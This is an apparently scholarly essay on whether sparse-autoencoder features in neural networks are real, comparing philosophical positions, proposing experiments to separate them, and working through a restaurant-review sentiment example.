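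### What could take the place of renormalisation

Physicists can often explain why fine detail stops mattering, but researchers studying neural networks mostly have to test whether it does. Whole dictionaries of features have done poorly on this test. GPT-4 performed much worse when a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions replaced its activations, so the detail that the dictionary left out mattered considerably.

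High-dimensional geometry gives one reason to expect some insensitivity. Adding a random vector of length L to an activation with n numbers typically changes the strength along any fixed direction by about L/√n, which is about 4% of L when n is 512. Random disturbances therefore barely affect a feature, but they affect meaningless directions just as little, so this can't explain why particular features would be reliable. The detail that a dictionary leaves out also isn't random, since the network computed it and may use it.

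Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and others have proposed using renormalisation to study networks. To support an argument like Fraser's about features, the procedure would have to remove detail step by step while keeping the network's outputs nearly the same. It would also have to show that many different networks, or many descriptions of one network, end up with the same few parameters. Removing detail until the description is short would not be enough, because any compression method does that.

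It is also unclear what would count as scale in a neural network. In physics, scale is distance or energy, and the size of each correction depends on it in a known way. Dictionary size is a poor substitute because latents do not become finer in a regular way as dictionaries grow. Edit size is better because the bound shows how the error grows with it. But edit size measures how far someone moves an activation rather than how much detail a description includes, and even a small edit can depend on very fine detail.

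The analogy therefore only partly supports effective realism about features. It shows that a description can be true without being fundamental or exact, but it does not supply the reason physicists have for expecting their descriptions to survive new discoveries.

### Finding the boundary without waiting for failures

This gap makes it easy to misuse the idea of a regime. If a researcher can shrink the regime after every failure, no result can count against the feature. Someone who learns about the coffins and then says that the coffee feature is valid "outside funerals" has only listed an exception. A regime can also be too small to be interesting, since almost any description holds on a single well-chosen input.

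The researcher therefore needs to find the boundary without relying on the failures it is supposed to explain. For edit size, the bound makes this possible. In the worked example, it implies that the linear description should be accurate to about 10% at an edit size of 0.5 and much less accurate at 2. If the error were already 40% at 0.5, the researcher could not save the claim by moving the boundary.

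For inputs, one candidate is the SAE's reconstruction error. A researcher can calculate it for a new text before checking whether the feature behaves as described, and could decide in advance to trust the feature only where the error is low. But this might not have caught the mistake about coffins. An SAE can reconstruct the activation for "coffin" well by using a latent for "coff", and the mistake is in the latent's description. To find it, someone has to think of trying a text that contains the token without the topic.

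## Observations that would separate the positions

A researcher who redraws a feature's limits after each failure can never be wrong about it, and defenders of the other positions can protect their views in similar ways. If the same direction appears in every training run, a naive realist will say that the method has found one of the network's own units. A perspectival realist will call the direction robust, a structural realist will say that it belongs to the shared structure, and an instrumentalist will say that a useful tool is easy to build. If the direction appears in only half the runs, the naive realist can blame the method and the others can adjust just as easily, so they may disagree only about words.

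### The objection that the dispute is verbal

The philosopher Arthur Fine made a general version of this objection in *The Natural Ontological Attitude* (1984). He argued that realists and anti-realists both accept well-supported scientific results, much as they accept everyday facts. Realists then add that the results are really true, while anti-realists add a theory of truth. Fine recommended accepting the results without either addition. A follower of Fine would accept that Arabic text raises the strength along a certain direction and that edits along it change the output, without adding the realist's claim or the anti-realist's theory.

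This is good advice when two people agree about the result of every possible experiment. But people who hold different views about features often have reason to expect different results from experiments that nobody has run. To reveal these differences, each side should name in advance a result that it would count against its own view.

Suppose a naive realist gives some outcome a probability of 0.9, and an instrumentalist, who has no particular expectation, gives it 0.5. If the outcome occurs, the odds shift towards naive realism by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If it doesn't, they shift towards instrumentalism by a factor of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The naive realist risks more, but someone who could explain both results equally well gains nothing from either.

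Naive realists must also say which method they expect to find the canonical units, since they claim only that a good enough one would. They have some reason to distrust current methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. Each SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A failed prediction therefore counts against naive realism only to the extent that the named method works on data with known answers.

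### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

A prediction is also worthless if a network that has learned nothing would fulfil it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this for the most common evidence that latents are meaningful, which is that people or language models can describe them. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Heap and colleagues used Pythia transformers with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions:

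- **Trained.** The ordinary model.
- **Untrained.** The model with its starting weights.
- **Fully randomised.** Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- **Partly randomised.** The same, but with the trained weights that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.
- **Noise control.** The trained model, but with a fresh random vector in place of each token, so that the same word enters differently every time.

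The TopK SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions and 32 latents active at a time. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the latent, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples also activated the latent. These judgments were scored by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

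The noise control scored close to 0.5. The untrained and randomised models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, and for the largest Pythia model their results overlapped with the trained model's. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Training on a billion tokens gave similar results, as did using dictionaries 16 to 128 times the size of the activations.

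The scores also did not distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction, but their interpretability scores were about the same.

One likely reason is that text has structure of its own. A random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can learn to detect the word. In one fully randomised model, a latent in layer 20 was most active on texts mentioning Tony Stark, Starkville and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. Its description referred to people or entities with authority, but the latent seems to have tracked only the token "Stark".

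Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activation is spread across tokens. If a share pᵢ of a latent's total activation falls on token i, the entropy is −Σpᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 when all the activation falls on one token and 3 when it is spread equally over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while latents from the random models usually remained specific to one or a few tokens. Some latents in the trained models also responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

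A high average interpretability score is not evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs find more in trained models than in randomised ones, and the entropy results suggest that SAEs do. The reproducibility of latents across seeds also separates trained from randomised models, since Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable latents in a randomised GPT-2.

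A second control keeps the trained network but makes the dictionary random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, keeping parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. SAEs whose latent directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Any test of features needs both controls, because the first checks whether the network's training matters and the second whether the dictionary's training does.

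### Translating between dictionaries of different sizes

For the first test, a researcher trains a small and a large SAE on the same activations and holds out a fifth of the large dictionary's latents. The researcher uses the rest to develop a rule that predicts when a latent is active, given only its direction and the small dictionary. The rule might write the direction as a weighted sum of up to four directions from the small dictionary, and predict activity when the same weighted sum of their latent values passes a cutoff. The researcher then applies the unchanged rule to the held-out latents. As a control, the researcher repeats the procedure with a small dictionary of random directions.

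Perspectival realists who treat dictionary size as a level of detail need a single rule that covers most latents, while pluralists expect no such rule. Naive realists who trust SAEs expect that, once both dictionaries are large, pairing latents one to one will work nearly as well as weighted sums. Structural realists expect weighted sums to work much better than pairs.

Leask and colleagues determined which latents to exchange between dictionaries of different sizes by comparing the latents themselves, so their stitching does not test a rule on unseen latents. The closest evidence comes from dictionaries of equal size. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents from different seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. For each seed, Li computed an attribution graph, a table of how strongly each latent at the earlier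 layer affects each latent at the later one. Li then wrote each direction from one seed as a weighted sum of a few directions from another, and used these sums to rebuild the first seed's table from the second's.

The weighted sums scored 0.57 and one-to-one pairs scored 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a table of zeros. The sums also beat random combinations of the same size for every pair of seeds. Only 20% of the SAEs' decoder directions matched a single partner. These results favour the structural realist's prediction over the naive realist's.

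However, the sums worked much less well when Li used only active latents. For the latents active in the first seed, the score fell from 0.85 with all the second seed's latents to 0.47 with only its active ones. Most of this drop came from latents that just missed the cutoff for being active. Restoring the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. The two seeds seem to differ less in the directions available than in which latents are active on a given input.

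Li proves that if the weighted sums were exact, they would translate the table between dictionaries of any two sizes. But the experiments did not vary the size, and Li fitted a separate sum to every direction, so the tests differed from the fitting only in the texts used. The experiments therefore do not test the perspectival realist's prediction.

### Learned directions against random bases

The second test is whether individual directions matter or only the subspace they span. A researcher picks a group of latents that span a small subspace and draws many random bases of the same subspace. They then make edits of equal length along the learned and the random directions, and measure how well each edit changes one behaviour without changing others.

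The plane of the script and register directions, a and r, shows why random bases are needed for comparison. Suppose a unit edit along a changes a script score by 4 and doesn't change a register score, while a unit edit along r does the reverse. A unit edit at angle θ from a then changes the scores by 4 cos θ and 4 sin θ. Let selectivity be the larger squared change divided by the sum of the two squared changes. It is 1 along a and r, and ½ along the mixtures u and v. Its average over all angles is ½ + 1/π, about 0.82, so a learned direction with a selectivity of 0.85 would be barely better than the average random one.

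Naive realists expect the learned basis to outperform other bases in nearly every subspace. Structural realists who count only distances expect no basis to outperform the others, since distances do not favour one. Instrumentalists should also expect the learned basis to have no special advantage, because the SAE was not trained on the network's outputs. Effective realists expect the learned basis to do better for small edits and to lose its advantage beyond a size they can state.

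Several experiments approximate this test. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the model's output was more sensitive to moving an activation towards a combination of SAE latents than towards a random point from the distribution of activations. Combinations that preserved the relations among latents also behaved more like real activations than arbitrary combinations did. This suggests that the latents carry information about the computation, but that a list of them leaves out something important.

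Comparisons between latents and random directions depend on how the random directions are chosen. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports that random directions that match the way real activations vary change the output more than directions drawn evenly from the whole space. Using evenly drawn directions as the baseline would therefore exaggerate how much more latents affect the output than random directions do.

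Korznikov and colleagues tested editing with RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether researchers can change one fact without changing others. In their example, they replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit succeeds, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72, and SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting points scored 0.73. SAEs whose directions were frozen at those starting points scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

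The match at 0.73 is less damaging to learned directions than it appears. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore change a direction a good deal while leaving it "near random". The fully fixed random directions are a cleaner control. Learned directions scored higher than these, though the random ones achieved much of the same score. These experiments compare whole dictionaries rather than bases of one small subspace, so they give naive realists only modest support.

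### A second task that nobody planned for

The third test applies the pragmatist's criterion of unplanned use to many features at once. For each of 50 properties, one team chooses the latent that detects it best and fits a linear probe for it. A second team, without knowing the choices, sets another task for each property, such as finding mislabelled examples or steering the model's output. The researchers then score the latents, the probes and the best latents from a random dictionary on this second task.

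The random dictionary matters because even random directions can succeed on the first task. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed all the directions at random, the single best latent detected properties such as sentiment with an average accuracy of 0.70, the same as an ordinary SAE at that sparsity. Their dictionaries for Gemma had 73,728 latents, so some would fit a property by chance, but very few of those should also fit an unplanned second task.

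A naive realist expects latents to do better than probes on the second task, because the researchers fitted each probe to the first task. A structural realist expects subspaces to succeed, but not necessarily single latents. An instrumentalist expects features to succeed only to the extent that the two tasks are similar. Pragmatists who follow Chang need at least some features to succeed on both tasks, or they would have few features to call real.

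Only scattered results exist so far. The latent for ungrammatical sentences also helped to find labelling errors, but so did logistic regression. The "living room" latent failed on French. Researchers chose both cases after seeing the results, whereas this test requires them to choose the properties in advance and count every failure.

### Limits predicted in advance

In the fourth test, a researcher predicts a limit for each of 100 features before measuring any of them, such as the edit size at which a linear description will be wrong by 10%. The researcher then measures the limits and checks whether the individual predictions were more accurate than a single limit for all the features. Effective realists must expect that they were, because they claim that a description can specify where it stops being accurate. The other positions do not depend on the result.

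Li's experiments give some evidence about a related limit. A TopK SAE activates only the k latents with the highest scores, so an inactive latent can score just below an active one. Li defines a latent's margin as the distance its score must move to switch it on or off. If k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5, 4, 3 and 2.9, the fourth latent is inactive with a margin of 0.1. An edit that raises its score by 0.2 makes its value jump from 0 to 3.1 and the third latent's value drop from 3 to 0. A linear description that assumes the same latents stay active will miss both changes.

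Such jumps were common. In five pairs of public SAEs, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li calculated the expected change in every score before the edit and then selected the top k again. Of the latents this method predicted would become active, 80% to 90% did, and it correctly predicted 82% to 92% of all those that became active. In one pair, the typical error in the predicted change of latent values fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

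But these limits seem to belong to the SAE more than to the network. Li put the predicted latent values back into the model and compared the resulting change in its preference for the correct verb form (as in "the keys are") with the change caused by the original edit. The average error was 0.285 for the improved predictions, 0.146 for the simpler linear ones, and 0.237 for predicting no change. When latents switch on and off, a change in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels much of the apparent change. Effective realists can therefore claim success in predicting when a description of latents will fail, but not yet when a description of the network's behaviour will fail.

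### The same activations with different later layers

The fifth test uses two copies of a network. The researcher freezes the early layers of one copy and trains its later layers on a new task. The two networks still have identical activations at the last frozen layer on every input, but they use those activations differently. The question is whether they share features at that layer.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that in a two-layer linear network, the geometry of the hidden activations can change without changing any output, and the outputs can change without changing the geometry. The hidden activation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x, so the second layer can compensate for any invertible linear map of the hidden activations, while changing W₂ alone affects only the outputs. In a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, they rearranged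 the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted digit in the training set. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, also concludes that one cannot generally expect measures of representation and of function to agree.

Training may still connect a network's task to its geometry. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and must output the input unchanged. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both work. If both weights have small random errors of equal spread, the expected squared error in the output is roughly proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second. Braun and colleagues prove that in their linear networks, the solutions that best tolerate weight errors all have the same inner products among hidden activations, and that the training data determine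 these inner products. Tolerance to input noise has no such effect. If ordinary training favours tolerance to weight errors, networks for different tasks will usually differ in geometry too, so researchers have to deliberately build the pair of networks for this test.

Structural realists who count only distances must say the two networks share all their features, so they cannot claim that a network's features alone explain its outputs. Those who also count effects must say the networks differ. Perspectival and effective realists will accept a shared feature only where edits have the same effects, while pragmatists can say the networks share features for reading properties but not for control. Naive realists must decide whether the canonical units belong to the activations or to the whole computation.

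SAE users face the same decision. A standard SAE would give both networks the same dictionary, because it is trained only on activations. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) points out that this training penalizes two reconstruction errors of equal length equally, even if one affects the output more. The paper uses gradients to account for the difference, and that method could give the two networks different dictionaries.

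Researchers can run a falsifiable test by training the later layers many times, on different tasks and from different seeds, and checking which directions they respond to. If the activations have canonical units, the later layers should respond to the same directions across runs when the tasks need the same properties. If only the subspace is real, different runs should respond to different directions within it.

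### The predictions side by side

The table gives the outcome that a holder of each position should commit to. "For", "against" and "mixed" mark cells where the experiments above provide evidence, and a dash means that the position requires no particular outcome.

| Position | 1. Translation | 2. Learned or random basis | 3. Unplanned task | 4. Advance limits | 5. Shared features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
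| Naive realism | Pairs nearly suffice (against) | Learned wins (mixed) | Latents beat probes (mixed) | – | Yes, if units belong to the activations |
| Perspectival realism | One rule fits unseen latents | Learned wins for the question behind it | Success on related questions | – | Where effects match |
| Pluralism | No single rule | Different bases win for different behaviours | Different dictionaries win | – | In some decompositions |
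| Pragmatism | – | – | Some features succeed twice (mixed) | – | For reading, not control |
| Structural realism, distances only | Sums far outdo pairs (for) | No basis wins (mixed) | Subspaces succeed | – | Yes |
| Structural realism, effects included | Sums far outdo pairs (for) | – | Subspaces succeed | – | No |
| Effective realism | – | Learned wins up to a stated edit size | Success within a stated range | Better than one common limit (mixed) | Where effects match |
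| Instrumentalism | – | No special advantage (mixed) | No success beyond the tasks' overlap (mixed) | – | No fact to settle |

All the marks are tentative because none of the experiments followed the full procedure. The last column has no marks because the researcher already knows how the two networks differ, and the answers show what people mean by "feature". Defenders of a position may want to amend its row, but they would have to do that before seeing the results.

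### What a result licenses

Winning one of these tests would support a narrower claim than people might be tempted to make. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to set out principles for reasoning from such results. In brief:

- **Principle 0.** What researchers observe depends on how they measure it.
- **Principle 1.** The choice of unit, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, is itself a hypothesis.
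- **Principle 2.** A network may contain information that it does not use.
- **Principle 3.** Showing that a part affects behaviour does not show what the part does.
- **Principle 4.** Knowing what each part does does not show how the parts depend on one another.
- **Principle 5.** Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider their choice of unit in its light.

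If learned directions do better in the second test, researchers may conclude that edits along them change the chosen behaviours more selectively than edits along random directions. By the third principle, they may not yet conclude that a direction's role is to represent script. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly switching off one brain region stops the birds singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region they soon recover. The sudden loss disrupts other regions, so the first experiment alone would suggest the wrong role for the region. Language models can also compensate for damage.

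The fourth principle gives a reason to edit features together as well as one at a time. While a mouse prepares a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either side could restore the other, which no experiment on one side alone would have shown. Similarly, two features that back each other up could both look unimportant in a test that edits only one at a time.

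Joshi and colleagues sort claims in a similar way, using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The first rung covers which things occur together, the second covers what happens if someone intervenes, and the third covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. A latent that detects refusals supports a claim on the first rung. An edit that makes refusals more common across many prompts supports a claim on the second, but it does not establish that the edit would have stopped the model from answering a particular harmful prompt.

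Stability favours a higher-level description only if that description still yields predictions that could fail. For their fifth principle, Hu and colleagues cite the finding that subspaces recur across seeds when individual latents do not, as a case where an explanation may be stable only at a higher level. But coarser descriptions are often more stable simply because they are less specific. For example, the whole 768-dimensional activation space of GPT-2 recurs in every run of an SAE, and this explains nothing about the network.

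### Positions that no test separates

Constructive empiricists can accept any row of the table as a claim about what researchers will observe without believing what it implies about unobserved things, so no result could separate them from a realist who makes the same predictions. Pragmatists and instrumentalists may predict different outcomes for the second and third tests. But an instrumentalist could drop those predictions and still hold that features are only tools, and would then disagree with a pragmatist only about what "real" means.

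The tests also do not separate epistemic from ontic structural realists, because the two agree about every relation. Structural realists who treat each feature as a line expect the same results as naive realists in the first two tests. Those who include a feature's effects in its structure could come to expect the same results if later layers were found to respond to a fixed set of directions.

Perspectival realism and Chakravartty's realism about dispositions are just as hard to tell apart, because both allow many true claims about how a network behaves under particular conditions. The first test separates them only if the perspectival realist holds that dictionary size is a level of detail. Otherwise, Fine's advice seems right for this pair and the others here, since the two sides agree about everything an experiment could show.

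## What a researcher would do differently under each position

Researchers who expect the same experimental results may still plan and report their work differently. Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model represents the sentiment of restaurant reviews (how positive or negative they are). The team plans to use the answer to flag negative reviews, make the model's replies to customers more cheerful, and correct the model's outdated information about slow service at one restaurant, the Red Lion.

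The team can start from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), which reports that, in a range of models, a single direction mostly captures sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. Removing this direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews. If guessing gave 50% accuracy, for example, a model that started at 90% would fall to about 60%. Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of this loss, so the team should record activations at punctuation as well as at words like "delicious".

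### How much each use requires

Applied to this project, the proposal from Joshi and colleagues that different tasks need different strengths of identification looks like this:

| Use | What the evidence must settle | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging negative reviews | Which reviews a linear classifier can separate | Any affine change of coordinates (an invertible linear map plus a shift) |
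| Making replies more cheerful | The subspace for sentiment | The choice of directions within it |
| Correcting one belief | Each individual direction | The order and scale of the directions |

A linear classifier can compensate for any affine change, so the team doesn't need a dictionary for flagging.

For steering, suppose verdicts on food and service lie along perpendicular unit directions f and s, and good reviews average 2 more than bad ones along each. Good reviews also mention dessert more often, so the average difference between good and bad reviews has a component along a dessert direction perpendicular to both. Projecting the difference onto the plane of f and s removes that component and leaves 2f + 2s. If the team had described the plane using g = (f + s)/√2 and h = (f − s)/√2 instead, it would have got 2√2g, which is the same vector. So it can steer overall sentiment without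 knowing which pair of directions is the right one.

Correcting the belief about the Red Lion's service requires an edit along s, because an edit of length 2 along g would change the verdicts on service and food by about 1.41 each.

The team can apply all three standards without contradiction because each applies to a different claim. If the team fails to identify s, its classifier still works. Its only mistake would be to treat the classifier's success as evidence that it had found s. The team can also keep the same philosophical position for every use, since the standards concern how much the evidence must establish, not whether the directions are the network's own.

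Joshi and colleagues offer these levels as a direction for research and ask which are sufficient in practice. Steering can also fail for reasons the levels don't cover, such as edits that are too large.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also use sentiment to illustrate what a team may write. Suppose a linear probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. The team may write that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that the model represents sentiment there, because the model may not use the information. If edits change the sentiment of the replies, the team may add that the edits have this effect under the tested conditions.

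Joshi and colleagues checked how often wording goes beyond evidence in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They placed each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's causal ladder. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than the method. The average rate was 64% for papers on finding circuits and 35% for applied papers. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text.

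These figures are rough because language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 picked out and classified the claims under human oversight, and seven models, including Opus, then reclassified them. Their agreement about the wording was 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. The fact-checking covered only 43 claims.

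The result also depends on the coding rules, which counted "may encode" the same as "encodes". When the researchers excluded gaps that came only from conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47%. Their codebook treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors treats it as a claim about association. The study is therefore evidence that papers often use wording readers could take too strongly. As Joshi and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that the findings are wrong or that the papers' authors intended the stronger reading.

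### Naive realism and consistency across runs

A naive realist on the team would look for a sentiment feature that belongs to the network itself. They would train SAEs of several sizes, each from several seeds, and prefer the size at which the features are most consistent across seeds. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that the field should prioritize such consistency. Without it, they say, researchers must reinterpret the latents after every run, and others struggle to replicate circuits built from them.

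Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), pairs latents one to one, as Paulo and Belrose did, and averages the pairs' cosine similarities, ignoring signs. Three pairs with similarities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.30 would score 0.70.

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that high consistency is achievable, though they had selected the training settings that gave the highest score. Similarity also varied widely around this average. About 8% of the pairs had a similarity below 0.34, and the rarest latents averaged 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were, giving the closest pairs an average of 8.3 out of 10 and the most distant 1.7.

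A latent for general sentiment would probably be common enough to recur, but one for sarcastic praise might not be. The team should therefore report how well its own latent recurs, not just the dictionary's average. It should also check when the latent is active, because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, dictionaries can be fairly stable across runs while the latent values are not.

Consistency is an imperfect guide to dictionary size because a dictionary that is too large can contain the right features and still score poorly on consistency. On artificial data with 80 known features, SAEs with 160 latents matched the known features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because the spare latents made several good matches available in each run. With 800 known features and only 80 latents, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

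The naive realist may write "the model has a sentiment feature" and stop testing once the same latent appears in almost every run, edits along it have the predicted effects, and larger dictionaries leave it intact. The last condition might never hold. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs can slightly lower their loss by covering one continuous feature with more and more latents. If degrees of sentiment lie along a curve, larger dictionaries may keep producing new latents for mild approval, delight and the degrees in between.

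The characteristic mistake is to blame the method after every failure and train another SAE, instead of naming in advance a method whose failure would count against the feature. Sometimes the method is at fault. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual encoder with a separate search for the best latent values for each activation. Directions were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE methods, and latent values were 35.9% more consistent.

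### When several bases are equally good

One reply to Song and colleagues is that consistency of individual features may be the wrong aim, because a concept with several dimensions can have several valid SAE bases. Gerasimov and colleagues credit this argument to Bhalla and colleagues. In the restaurant example, one run might find the directions f and s, and another g and h. Each direction has a cosine of 0.71 with its match in the other run, so the PW-MCC is 0.71, although both runs describe the same plane perfectly.

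*PhysSAE* (2026) applies this reading to networks that solve physics equations. Matched directions from different seeds had an average similarity of about 0.35, which the paper interprets as different but equally valid decompositions. But poorly trained SAEs could also disagree this much, so low similarity alone doesn't show that the decompositions are valid. High similarity can also be misleading. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), related work by the same researchers found that Archetypal SAEs are stable because they share a starting point, not because their directions are constrained.

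Song and colleagues reply that even if a decomposition is valued only for its usefulness, it is more useful if it is stable. They accept that researchers can explore with a single run, but want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measurements of stability. The conference version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), more modestly recommends that researchers report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes a similar recommendation.

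Much of the disagreement disappears if the team measures consistency at the level relevant to each claim. PW-MCC tests whether individual directions recur across runs, regardless of their order and scale, which matters for correcting the belief about the Red Lion. For steering, it is enough that the plane recurs, and for flagging, it is enough that classifiers from different runs flag the same reviews. Song and colleagues list agreement between subspaces as future work.

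### Perspectival realism and pluralism

A perspectival realist would first state the question, because different questions require different distinctions. Flagging reviews requires only overall sentiment, while correcting the belief requires separate verdicts on food and service. For each question, they would use the smallest dictionary whose features track the property accurately enough and have the predicted effects.

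A perspectival realist would also report which texts they compared. Joshi and colleagues note that if honesty and formality go together in a dataset, a feature that seems to track one could equally track the other. If negative reviews tend to be longer, a "sentiment" feature might track length. The perspectival realist could therefore write, "Among restaurant reviews of similar length, this direction tracks sentiment." They would stop when the feature had passed its tests and a different method, such as a probe, supported the same conclusion.

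Under perspectival realism, an error still counts as a failure of the feature if the original question covered that case. The original question was about restaurant reviews, including sarcastic ones, so the feature has failed if it misclassifies the sarcastic ones. Saying that sarcasm belongs to another perspective doesn't excuse the error, though the position makes it tempting to explain every failure this way.

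A pluralist would deliberately use different methods, perhaps an SAE and singular value decomposition, and would not expect one dictionary size to suit both. They might write, "One decomposition has a single sentiment feature, while another has separate features for food and service." They could stop after testing the predictions that differ between the two decompositions. Their typical mistake is to skip those tests, or to keep defending a decomposition after it fails one.

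### Pragmatism and instrumentalism

A pragmatist would try prompting and logistic regression first. They would turn to a dictionary only if these didn't work well enough or the team didn't know what to look for. They would then use whichever dictionary size worked best on validation data. They would report how well the tool did on new reviews compared with the simpler methods, and stop when it was good enough to use. They could write, "This classifier catches 90% of negative reviews." If the team could rely on the same direction for detection, steering and prediction, a follower of Chang could also write that the model has a sentiment feature.

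Under Google DeepMind's programme, researchers are meant to choose tasks on which success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal, but they could settle for an easy proxy. Reviews that contain "awful" or "delicious" are easy to classify, and a list of such words would do nearly as well. A better test would include reviews that imply an opinion without using such words, like "We waited an hour for our soup."

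An instrumentalist could use the same methods, dictionary and stopping rule, but would write only that adding a certain direction makes replies more cheerful. A constructive empiricist could write "the model has a sentiment feature" without taking a view on whether it is true. Both may stop asking too soon why a tool works. If the classifier relied on exclamation marks, they might not find out until customers changed their punctuation and it started making errors.

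### Structural and effective realism

A structural realist would train several SAEs of moderate size from different seeds and look for groups of latents. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, latents that jointly represent a curve tend to be active together or one after another as the input moves along it. The researcher could vary a review gradually from furious to delighted and collect the latents that respond in each SAE. They would then compare the subspaces spanned by these latents between SAEs, using random subspaces of the same dimension as a baseline.

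The structural realist would report the subspace's dimension and how closely it recurs, and might write, "Sentiment varies within a two-dimensional subspace that we found from every seed." They would not be troubled if probes trained on film reviews and restaurant reviews found different directions, because, as Joshi and colleagues note, each may capture part of the same higher-dimensional representation. They would stop adding seeds and latents once these no longer changed the subspace. Their typical mistake is to enlarge the subspace until it recurs. They may also assume, without editing the geometry to check, that the network uses it.

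An effective realist could take the direction from a probe or from a dictionary of any size that passed its first tests, and would spend most of the project testing the direction's limits. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state what a result applies to "and not beyond". The realist might write, "On English restaurant reviews, edits up to length 0.5 change the reply's sentiment score in proportion to their length, to within 10%." They would predict these limits, test the feature inside and outside them, and stop if the predictions held.

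The researcher should not narrow the range after each failure, for example by excluding sarcastic reviews, then long ones, then reviews of pubs.
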